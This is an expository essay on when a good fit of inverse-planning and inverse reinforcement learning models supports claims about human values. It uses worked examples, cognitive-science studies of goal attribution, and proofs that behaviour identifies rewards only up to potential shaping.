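# When a good fit of inverse-planning models supports claims about human values

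## What inverse-planning models infer and how their fit is measured

Inverse planning is a method for inferring what an agent wants, and sometimes what it believes, from what it does. The modeller assumes that the agent planned its actions, then infers which goals would explain them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning form of this method. It infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Someone trying to collect as much of this reward as possible over time would have behaved roughly as the observed person did. Researchers have fitted such models to many kinds of behaviour, including taxi routes, car ownership and the reading of serial fiction.

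Many of these models fit their data well, and some AI researchers hope to use the fitted reward function as a description of what the people in the data value. Others reply that a good fit does not justify this, or justifies it only under assumptions that behaviour alone cannot check. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a given model fits and which of several claims about values the fit is meant to support.

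### Where the methods come from

The economic tradition is the oldest. In 1987 John Rust published a study of when a city bus company replaced its engines, and inferred from those decisions the costs that the person in charge was weighing. Economists call this structural estimation. It recovers the preferences and beliefs behind choices, whereas a purely statistical model only summarises the choices. The extra effort is worthwhile when a government considers a policy it has never tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning methods, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate had hardly varied, past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences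 under the high tax and calculated how people with those preferences would buy and sell cars at other rates.

In machine learning, the starting points are Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* supplied the first algorithms. Ng and Russell saw a scientific use, finding out which reward a natural system such as an animal is optimising, and a practical one, teaching a machine a skill from an expert's demonstrations. The practical use has grown more. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

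In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed the same mathematics as a theory of how people interpret one another's actions. When we see a woman stop in the street, turn round and run, we wonder whether she has changed her mind or forgotten something. On their account, we use an intuitive theory of how people plan to work backwards from her actions to the reason for them.

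Interest from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want, comes mostly through the machine-learning line of work. Designers often cannot write down a suitable reward for a machine. Rawat and Rust give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. One alternative is imitation learning, in which the machine copies what a person does in each situation. But the machine then repeats the person's mistakes, and copying gives little guidance in situations the person never met or when the machine's abilities differ from the person's. A machine that had the person's values could work out what to do in those cases. If the recovered values are wrong, however, the machine may still fail in new situations. Rawat and Rust warn that a driving system with a wrongly identified reward may do well in the city where its data came from and fail in the countryside.

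### The parts of a model

A model begins with an environment: the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. For someone crossing a town on foot, the states might be street corners and the actions directions. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A person's policy fully describes how they behave in that environment but doesn't explain why.

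To infer a reward function from a policy, a modeller must make an assumption about the planner, which is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including its biases and limits. Someone who eats unhealthy food may like it or may plan badly, so the modeller has to assume something about how well people plan before treating their meals as evidence of what they like. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every IRL algorithm needs such a behavioural model, but that the real relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex.

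The usual assumption is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. The modeller first computes the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that the person can expect afterwards. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and the rationality coefficient β sets how sharply. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. Baker and colleagues describe the trade-off for someone walking towards a goal. A high β fits a direct path very well and a wandering one very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

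The formula does not specify why people sometimes take the lower-valued action. Economists who follow Rust attribute the randomness to passing tastes that the person feels but the modeller cannot see, so the person always picks what is best at that moment. In maximum-entropy IRL, the modelled agent receives a small bonus for varying its choices. The first Bayesian version of IRL, by Ramachandran and Amir, treats the deviations as errors. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model generate exactly the same behaviour once their scales match, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. This does not matter for prediction, but it matters a good deal for inferring values, because a detour that one modeller treats as noise may be something the walker wanted.

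To fit an inverse-planning model, a computer takes a candidate reward function, solves the planning problem for it, and multiplies together the probabilities that the resulting policy gives to the person's actual choices. This product is the likelihood. The computer then adjusts the reward function to raise the likelihood and repeats the process. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, such as a route's distance and hilliness. With such a reward, the best-fitting weights in the maximum-entropy version make the simulated traveller accumulate, on average, the same discounted total of each feature as the real one. This match covers only the features the modeller listed, so it is no evidence about scenery or fear of a particular junction if neither was included.

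A Bayesian modeller keeps several hypotheses in play, each with a probability. Baker and colleagues write the rule for goals as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which comes from the planner. The second is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the final, or posterior, probabilities, the modeller divides each product by the sum of the products for all the goals.

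### A worked example: two cafés

Café A is two blocks from a person's door and café B is one block away. Each block walked subtracts 1 from the person's utility, reaching the preferred café adds 3, and reaching the other adds nothing. β is 1, and the discount factor has no effect because the person makes only one choice. The person walks to A.

If the person prefers A, walking there has a value of 3 − 2 = 1, and walking to B has a value of −1. Under softmax choice, the probability of walking to A is 0.881. If the person prefers B, the values are −2 for A and 2 for B, and the probability of walking to A is 0.018. With equal priors, the posterior probability that a person who walks to A prefers A is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.018), or 0.98.

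Now suppose the modeller adds a third hypothesis, that the person prefers B but believes it is shut. For this person, finding a locked door subtracts a further 4, for annoyance and lost time. Going to B then has a value of −5, against −2 for A, and the probability of walking to A is 0.95. The modeller gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each.

| Hypothesis | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of walking to A | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three |
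|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 1 | −1 | 0.881 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Prefers B | −2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prefers B, believes it is shut | −2 | −5 | 0.95 | – | 0.35 |

The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the probability of "prefers A" has dropped from 0.98 to 0.64 because the modeller added a third hypothesis. The new hypothesis fits the walk slightly better than "prefers A" and comes second only because its prior was half as large. With equal priors on all three hypotheses, it would lead with a probability of 0.51.

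Published models also involve choices of this kind. The 2009 models of Baker and colleagues assume that the agent has full knowledge of its surroundings, so they cannot produce an explanation like the shut café. The group's later models, including those tested in experiments with stories about food trucks, infer beliefs and desires together.

### What a model can fit

People say that a model "fits" when they have compared its output with any of several quite different things.

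The most obvious test of fit uses the choices from which the modeller estimated the reward, but a good fit to these is easy to achieve. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that always fits them perfectly, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β at 1, the value of every future state is then zero, and the softmax formula returns the person's original behaviour exactly. For someone who goes to café A on 88 mornings in 100 and café B on the rest, this gives a reward of −0.13 for A and −2.12 for B. These rewards are only the logarithms of how often the person chooses each café. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the more general point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

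A stricter test uses held-out choices, which the same people made under the same conditions but which were not used to fit the model. Ziebart and colleagues did this with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths, according to Rawat and Rust. A model that had only memorised the quirks of particular trips would not predict that well. But held-out choices share the circumstances of the original ones, which limits how well they can distinguish between models. To predict the next morning's walk, the modeller averages the predictions of the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. If the person's beliefs stay the same, the chance of another walk to A is 0.86 under the model with two hypotheses and 0.89 under the model with three. Observing one more morning will therefore hardly help to choose between the models, although they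 give very different probabilities that the person prefers A.

The two models make different predictions if the owner of café B hangs a large "open" sign where the person is bound to see it. The two-hypothesis model still gives A a probability of 0.86, but the three-hypothesis model drops to 0.57, since anyone who had avoided B only because of a false belief will now go there. Testing the models in this changed environment requires a counterfactual prediction, which is a prediction of behaviour in circumstances that differ from those in which the data were gathered. Such predictions are the main reason for estimating rewards, but they test a model only when somebody observes behaviour in the changed circumstances. The Danish tax calculation by itself applies a fitted model without testing it.

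Baker and colleagues instead measured how well their model matched observers' judgments. They showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes, asked which goal each agent was pursuing, and compared the ratings with the model's probabilities. The agents were moving dots whose paths the experimenters had designed, so they had no real preferences for the model to infer. A close match therefore supports a theory of how observers attribute goals, but observers can be mistaken. Suppose someone prefers café B but goes to café A because they think B is shut. If every passer-by concludes that this person likes A best, a model that reproduces the passers-by's judgments perfectly will make the same mistake.

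### Three claims that a fit may have to support

If a man watches short videos on his phone in bed from eleven until one, night after night, a reward function that gives videos a high reward and sleep a low one will fit his evenings closely, including evenings that the modeller held out. Whether it describes his values depends on what we mean by "values".

The predictive claim is that the fitted reward forecasts what he will do. For tomorrow night it probably does.

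The psychological claim is that the fitted reward describes goals that cause his behaviour. This may well be false. Perhaps he picks up the phone to set an alarm and keeps scrolling out of habit, and if he owned an alarm clock he would be asleep by a quarter past eleven without missing anything. In that case the predictive claim is also limited, because the forecast would fail on the first night with the clock. But the predictive claim can hold even when the psychological claim is false. A habit can be so stable that a reward function predicts it through many changes of circumstance while corresponding to nothing he is trying to achieve.

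The endorsement claim is that the fitted reward describes what he would stand by on reflection. Suppose he wants the videos at midnight, looks forward to them during dinner and charges his phone for them. The psychological claim is then true. But at breakfast he may say, calmly and sincerely, that he would rather be a person who slept. An assistant that planned his evenings by the fitted reward would still keep showing him videos.

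High likelihoods and good held-out predictions are direct evidence for the predictive claim. Success in changed environments extends that claim to more situations. It can also support the psychological claim, because different causes of the same habit often lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Observers' judgements are evidence about the man being modelled only to the extent that the observers are good judges. To support the endorsement claim, the data would have to include some sign of his reflection, such as leaving his phone in the kitchen to limit his own later choices. Even then, a modeller would have to decide whether leaving the phone there or getting up at midnight to fetch it is the better guide to what he values.

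## The case that a good fit is evidence of a person's goals

On the most hopeful reading, a good fit means the modeller has found some of the causes of a person's behaviour. Researchers who study animals state this view most directly. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) distinguishes recordings, which only describe behaviour, from the strategy that produces it, and offers IRL as a way to infer the strategy from the recordings. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, apply a similar idea to mice, using tracking to show how a mouse moves and fitted rewards to infer what it is trying to do. For people, much of the evidence comes from experiments in which observers watch an agent and judge what it wants.

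### Why goals seem to explain more than a summary of behaviour

Defenders of this view start from the everyday theory that beliefs and desires cause actions. We expect people to choose efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they believe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting others the intentional stance. If people plan in roughly this way, a modeller who reasons back from an action to a goal is recovering one of the action's causes.

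A goal is also a compact description that carries over to new settings. A list of the turns a commuter takes doesn't help much when the council closes a street, but anyone who knows that she is going home can work out a new route for her. Baker and colleagues make this point about older methods of recognising plans, some of which needed a large record of past actions to estimate how people with a given goal behave. Assuming that people plan efficiently yields predictions without such a record. Infants seem to reason similarly. Once they have seen someone pursue a goal efficiently, they expect that person to pursue it by the most efficient means even after the surroundings change.

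Baker and colleagues also describe behaviour that is particularly strong evidence of a goal. A person usually walks home directly but sometimes strays a few blocks. One detour could be chance, but if she passes the same market whether she starts from work, the doctor's or a meeting across town, she probably means to go there. Suppose a modeller gives a deliberate stop at the market a prior probability of 0.1, and thinks she would pass it on 80% of walks if she meant to stop there and on 20% if she did not. One walk past the market raises the probability to 0.31, two to 0.64 and three to 0.88. The low prior matters because a modeller can explain almost any path by inventing enough small errands along it.

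The last part of the argument is that models can be tested against rivals. A modeller removes one component, such as the actor's beliefs, refits the model and compares the two versions. If the version without beliefs does clearly worse, defenders take this as a reason to think that beliefs help explain the actor's behaviour. This reasoning holds only if the rivals could have done better, and critics of flexible Bayesian models doubt that they often could.

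### Goals in mazes

In 2009, Baker and colleagues ran three maze experiments in which they told participants that the moving dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, the maze had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway along the alien's path, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was.

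Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one goal throughout, and any detour is noise. The changing-goal model lets the alien switch goals, and the subgoal model lets it visit one other place before its final goal. The heading rule uses only the latest step and assumes the alien probably wants whatever it just moved towards.

In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path before judging which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched an alien reach the same goal along up to four paths. After each path, they rated how likely the alien was to take a direct route from a new starting point rather than one through a possible stopping place.

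The table shows the correlation between each model and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation to compute these figures, so a model can't score higher just because it has more parameters.

| Model | Judging the goal during the path | Judging the goal in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
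| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heading rule did almost as well as the best planning model, because all four models gave similar answers for most of the animations. It did worse mainly on a few animations in which the wall had a gap. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap, so one that walked round the wall was more likely to want A. At a moment when the alien's latest steps suited both goals equally well, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models reproduced this preference, while the heading rule gave A and B about the same rating.

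The other two experiments separated the models more clearly. A fixed-goal model has to give the same answer for every point on a path, so it did badly when participants looked back at earlier moments. In the third experiment, it always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each stop as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more changes. Only the subgoal model could infer that the alien meant to pass through a particular square, and it also tracked how participants' confidence grew from one path to the next.

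No single model fit best in all three comparisons. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers infer what kind of goal an agent has as well as which particular goal it is.

### Beliefs and desires at the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the maze models to actors who cannot see everything and may have false beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. A building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the building, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there is none in the scene.

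The model reaches the same conclusion by starting with many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs, all about equally probable. For each combination, it works out what the student can see from where he stands, updates his beliefs, and calculates the softmax probability of his next move, with a small penalty for every step. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make the whole walk probable. A student who liked Korean food best would probably have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second.

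In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the actor liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenes by varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. They analysed 73, leaving out five that were inconsistent with a rational actor.

The second experiment reversed the problem, using 19 scenes to test whether people who knew the actor's preferences could infer what he had seen. The 176 participants knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and both to Colombian, and that either of his two favourite carts might be closed. They could not see where the carts were and had to work out their positions from the way he searched.

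Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a component and with a model that used only cues from the actor's motion. They fitted each model to some of the scenes and tested it on the others, across 100,000 random splits.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
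| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The study's best support for the argument from competition is that removing a component of the model worsened other judgements as well as the corresponding one. If the model assumes that the actor always knows where the trucks are, his walk to the hidden spot and back makes little sense, so the model's inferences about what he wants are also wrong.

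The individual correlations need careful interpretation, however. A model based on motion cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did, but Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, which a correlation can hide. The 73 scenes came in seven basic types, and participants' ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, so the correlation for desires rests on less variety than the number of scenes suggests. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no relation to those ratings, with a partial correlation of 0.07 and a confidence interval that included zero. The model did correctly predict that beliefs would vary more than desires within each type.

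### Goals behind failed plans

Softmax choice allows for occasional wrong steps, but the modelled actor still knows the full value of every option. People often fail in ways this doesn't capture, such as leaving the house without their keys. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of an actor who looks a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. The actor may also carry out an action it did not intend or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

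The first experiment used mazes in which a player tries to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one maze, a player who wants the red gem uses a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, participants concluded that the player wanted the red gem, although they knew the player would never reach it. The softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem as the goal, because it was now the only gem the player could reach without a key.

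In the second experiment, the player stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the blocks spelled "paer", participants correctly guessed "pear", while the softmax model assigned higher probability to words such as "reap" that needed fewer further moves.

Alanqary and colleagues analysed ratings from 18 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second. Their full model correlated with the ratings at 0.87 and 0.86. Overall, it did better than softmax choice and versions that left out one kind of mistake. Softmax choice did slightly better when the player had made an unintended move, and it did well in the word task when a planning mistake took only one or two moves to undo. The full model was most useful for mistakes too large to explain as noise.

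Alanqary and colleagues' extension is important for defenders of the view that a good fit reveals goals, because it shows that goals can be inferred without assuming perfect planning. But the researchers designed the players' paths around the same kinds of mistake that they had built into the model, so their results are better evidence of how observers interpret these mistakes than of which mistakes people make.

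Newer studies have applied the approach to richer scenes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants watched an agent act on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. In other trials, they inferred its actions. Predictions from the study's planning model, GenEA, correlated with their judgements at 0.88, significantly better than those from simple heuristics and a rival planning model, TAMP. The 18 goal trials consisted of nine problems, each shown twice with different colours. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds costs that depend on the relationship between two people, and its model can also infer the relationship from their actions.

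The description of the environment matters too. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that a model that leaves out forces and masses infers goals less accurately.

### Explaining observers and explaining actors

These models are fitted to observers' ratings, so the fitted numbers aren't facts about the actors. The aliens and their paths were the same in the first two maze experiments, but the best-fitting β for the changing-goal model fell from 2.0 in the first to 0.5 in the second, and the fitted probability that the alien would change its goal after a step rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a noisier alien in the second experiment, perhaps because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, or because judging in hindsight was harder.

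Baker (2012) says in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, that the theory does not assume people always plan or act rationally. He argues that observers expect others to behave more or less rationally and attribute whatever mental states make the behaviour look most rational, which he calls "explanation by rationalization". An observer reasoning this way may well find a sensible goal behind a habit or a slip.

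In some experiments, the actor is invented, so the observers' conclusions can't be checked against a real person's goals. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023) describes a test in which people read about a single decision, made up by the researchers, to cooperate or defect on the game show Split or Steal. They drew consistent conclusions about how much the player cared about money and about unequal outcomes, and a model produced very similar ones.

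In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people to infer goals from written descriptions. They excluded six whose choice of the most likely goal matched the consensus less than 30% of the time. This is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it judges correctness by whether observers agree with each other.

Observers can also reason well and still be wrong. *What Are They Up To?* (2011) treats judging an intention as a compromise between what observers see and how likely they thought each intention was beforehand. If their expectations are wrong and the action is ambiguous, their conclusion will probably be wrong too.

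Even when observers are fairly accurate, two positive correlations do not guarantee a strong third one. If a model correlates with the ratings at *a*, and the ratings correlate with what actors really want at *b*, the correlation between the model and what actors want must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If *a* is 0.91, the figure for desires in the food-truck study, and *b* is 0.5, the model's correlation with what actors want could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.81. If *b* is 0.8 instead, the range is 0.48 to 0.98.

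In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues give a reason to expect accurate inferences about goals in some settings. Moving to reach food is an ancient activity in which the main thing to minimise is effort, so people may plan it well and also have accurate expectations about how others plan it. If so, the model's inferences would be correct about the actors as well as match the observers' judgments. But they add that people may apply the same expectations in settings where others do not plan well, including some that behavioural economists study.

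### Tests against known goals

Experimenters who know an agent's goal in advance can measure how accurately observers infer it. Pantelis and colleagues at Rutgers University created a virtual world whose agents switched between attacking, exploring, fleeing and gathering food, and asked people to identify each agent's current state. IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a short project summary from a graduate training programme, reports that people were right 52% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. A model that reproduced all their answers would be wrong about half the time. Averaging many observers' answers might give better accuracy, since some individual errors would cancel out.

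Alanqary and colleagues also scored observers' accuracy, awarding points in proportion to the probability that a participant gave the true goal. Participants averaged 28 points in the gem task and 37 in the word task. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 10 in the gem task or 20 in the word task, so those who remained were probably better judges than the original group. The true goal was the one the experimenters had in mind when they designed the path. The scores therefore show that observers can often recover a designer's intention, which is easier than recovering the goal of someone who isn't trying to make a clear example.

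Another kind of test uses no observers. Researchers give a simulated agent a known reward, record what it does and try to recover the reward from the record. Researchers who developed inverse rational control, a method for studying animals, tested it this way. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies the method to foraging. An animal may be wrong about how its surroundings work, such as how soon food will return to a place it has emptied, and still make the best choice given what it believes. Standard IRL treats how the environment works as known, so a researcher using it could mistake the animal's error for an odd preference. Inverse rational control estimates the animal's rewards and its beliefs about the environment together.

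In later versions, researchers first train a neural network to act well for every combination of rewards and internal pictures of the world in a large family, then search the family for the combination that best explains the recorded actions. Daptardar (2019), an early paper on this version, reports that the method recovers the true model of simulated agents within the error expected from a limited amount of data. Kwon, Schrater and Daptardar (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, report that recovery also succeeds when actions vary continuously and the experimenter cannot observe the noise in the agent's senses. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* (2023) reports that the method recovered a simulated agent's changing curiosity, its estimates of the reward probabilities and its confidence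 in those estimates. The researchers then applied the method to rats.

These tests show that the algorithm works and that the behaviour gives it enough information. But the simulated agents plan the way the fitted model assumes, so success doesn't show whether a rat or a person plans that way. In the café example, if a researcher simulated only customers who knew when the cafés were open, the two-hypothesis model would recover their preferences well. It would still infer the wrong preferences for a real customer who mistakenly believed that café B was shut.

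With real animals, researchers often have to rely on prediction. Jha and colleagues fitted reward functions to the behaviour of mice catching crickets and mice learning a labyrinth. The mice hunting crickets appeared to switch between a few objectives during a trial. In both tasks, the models predicted held-out actions and generated behaviour that shared key features with that of the real mice. These results are stronger evidence that the models can predict behaviour than that the mice have the inferred goals, since well-practised routines could produce the same actions.

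*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* (2024) provides a more direct test. Humans and monkeys performed a task in which different strategies could succeed. The researchers modelled two main objectives that a player might pursue and used simulations to find features of behaviour that distinguish the two. When they instructed human players to use one objective or the other, they could infer from those features which objective the players were using. They then applied the method to the monkeys, who cannot follow such instructions.

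Real people brought their own reflexes and errors to this task, so the method's success here is stronger evidence than recovering objectives from simulated agents. It supports the psychological claim in a narrow case, where there are two candidate objectives and the researchers have worked out beforehand how the resulting behaviour should differ. For the monkeys, the inference also depends on similar behaviour having a similar cause in both species. Instructions would help less with the man who watches videos in bed. A researcher could tell him to watch for pleasure one night and to scroll absent-mindedly the next, and might learn to distinguish the two. But to check whether the method is right about his ordinary evenings, the researcher would need independent evidence of why he watches when nobody has told him to.

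## The case that behaviour narrows rewards to a set but no further

Suppose a modeller knows exactly how someone plans, including how noisy their planning is. She also knows the environment, the discount factor and the person's beliefs, and she has unlimited records of their actions. Even then, she can usually narrow the reward only to a set of functions that all produce the same behaviour. People who raise this objection accept that a good fit is informative, because it rules out many rewards, but they object to treating any one reward in the set as the person's goals.

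### Rewards that fit a perfect planner

The problem is clearest for someone who always takes the best available action. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, because no action is better than any other if every situation is worth the same. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits both a surgeon's working day and a burglar's perfectly.

Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. In each state, the action the person takes must have a long-run value at least as high as every alternative. These conditions are linear inequalities, and any reward that satisfies them all fits the behaviour perfectly, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere. To choose among the rest,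 Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This preference may be sensible, but it comes from the modeller, because all the candidates fit the behaviour equally well.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If a modeller multiplies every state's reward by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to each one, a perfect planner will behave the same in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this with counting money in cents instead of dollars. For four states, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The choice of units matters only for comparing how strongly two people feel.

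Other ambiguities concern what the person wants. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze takes the shortest route to square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations fit every move in that maze. An experimenter who can rebuild the walls can find out whether y is rewarding, and can then look for the distances at which the agent chooses y over x. In this example, it does so when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

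### What softmax choice reveals

Softmax choice removes the problem of the constant reward. If all actions are equally valuable, the softmax formula predicts random choice, so a modeller can reject a constant reward for anyone who regularly favours one action. How often the person takes the worse action also shows how much worse it is for them.

To see how much we can recover, take the softmax probabilities of two actions, a and b, in the same state and divide one by the other. The sum in the denominator is the same for both, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

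ln[P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β·[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

The left side is observable, and the right side contains only the difference between the two long-run values. In the café example, the person walks to A with probability 0.881 and to B with probability 0.119. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, the difference between the values 1 and −1. Values of 101 and 99 also differ by 2, so they would produce the same probabilities.

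A modeller can therefore subtract any number she likes from the value of every action in a state, and a different number in each state, without changing the predicted behaviour. Call the number for state s Φ(s). The new action values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and the value of being in the state also falls by Φ(s). To find a reward that produces these new values, the modeller takes the new value of the action and subtracts the discounted new value of the states to which it leads. This gives

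r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′. This change is potential shaping, and the function Φ is the potential.

The change in reward works like a system of deposits. On leaving a state, the person pays that state's deposit and receives the discounted deposit of the next state. They then pay the next state's deposit when they leave it, so the intermediate payments cancel along any route. With γ below 1 and a finite number of states, only the first payment remains in the long run. Every route from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same total, and the person has no reason to change course.

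van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, with β and γ fixed, every reward that produces the same softmax behaviour is a shaped version of the true one. The formula therefore describes the whole set for rewards that depend on the state and the action.

### Turning left or right

A small example shows how different the rewards in the set can be. From a start state, a person turns left to reach state L or right to reach state R, and then stays there forever. The true reward is 1 for turning left and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Turning left has a long-run value of 1 and turning right has a value of 0, so the person turns left with probability 0.731.

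If Φ(R) is 10 and Φ is 0 elsewhere, the reward for turning left stays at 1. The reward for turning right becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each later step in R has a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The endless run of −1s is worth −10 on arrival in R, or −9 when discounted one step back to the turn, so it cancels the 9. Turning right is again worth 0 in total, and the person again turns left with probability 0.731.

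The two rewards describe very different people. One likes turning left and is indifferent to everything else. The other loves turning right but is mildly miserable in R forever afterwards, like someone offered a large signing bonus for a job they would dislike. We cannot tell which person is choosing, however many choices we observe at this junction.

A change in the environment could distinguish the two rewards. Suppose a builder reroutes the right-hand road so that it also leads to L. With the true reward, the person still turns left with probability 0.731. With the shaped reward, turning right now brings the reward of 9 without the penalty that used to follow, so the probability of turning left drops to 0.0003.

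A third reward is less strange and perhaps more troubling. Setting Φ(L) to −1.11 and Φ to 0 elsewhere removes the reward for turning left and gives each step in L a reward of 0.11. A person with this reward doesn't care about the turn but likes being in L.

| Reward | Turning left | Turning right | Each step in L | Each step in R | P(left) at first | P(left) once both roads lead to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
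| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Shaped, Φ(R) = 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.0003 |
| Shaped, Φ(L) = −1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.5 |

Wanting to turn left differs from wanting to be in L in the way that enjoying a journey differs from enjoying the destination. Most people would count that as a difference in values, but we cannot tell from the original behaviour which one the agent wants.

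Letting the reward depend on where an action leads, as well as on the action itself, does not solve the problem. Shaping then adds 9 to a right turn only when it ends in R, and nothing when it ends in L. With this reward, the person turns left with probability 0.731 after the roadworks too. But before the roadworks a right turn never ended in L, so no choice depended on the reward for that outcome, and the modeller can set it to any number and still fit the original data perfectly.

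Skalse and Abate prove that if an action's outcomes have even slightly different probabilities in a new environment, the rewards that fit the old behaviour always include some that differ about as much as two rewards can in the new one. Suppose turning right leads to L or R with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for ending in L and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for ending in R leaves the average unchanged, so the behaviour stays the same. But if the probability of L rises to 51%, these changes add 20 to the average reward for turning right, which is far more than anything else in the example is worth.

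Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor. In the left-right example, someone with a γ of 0.8 cares less about the future misery in R, so it offsets only 4 of the reward of 9 for turning right. The probability of turning left is then 0.018 under the shaped reward but still 0.731 under the true reward.

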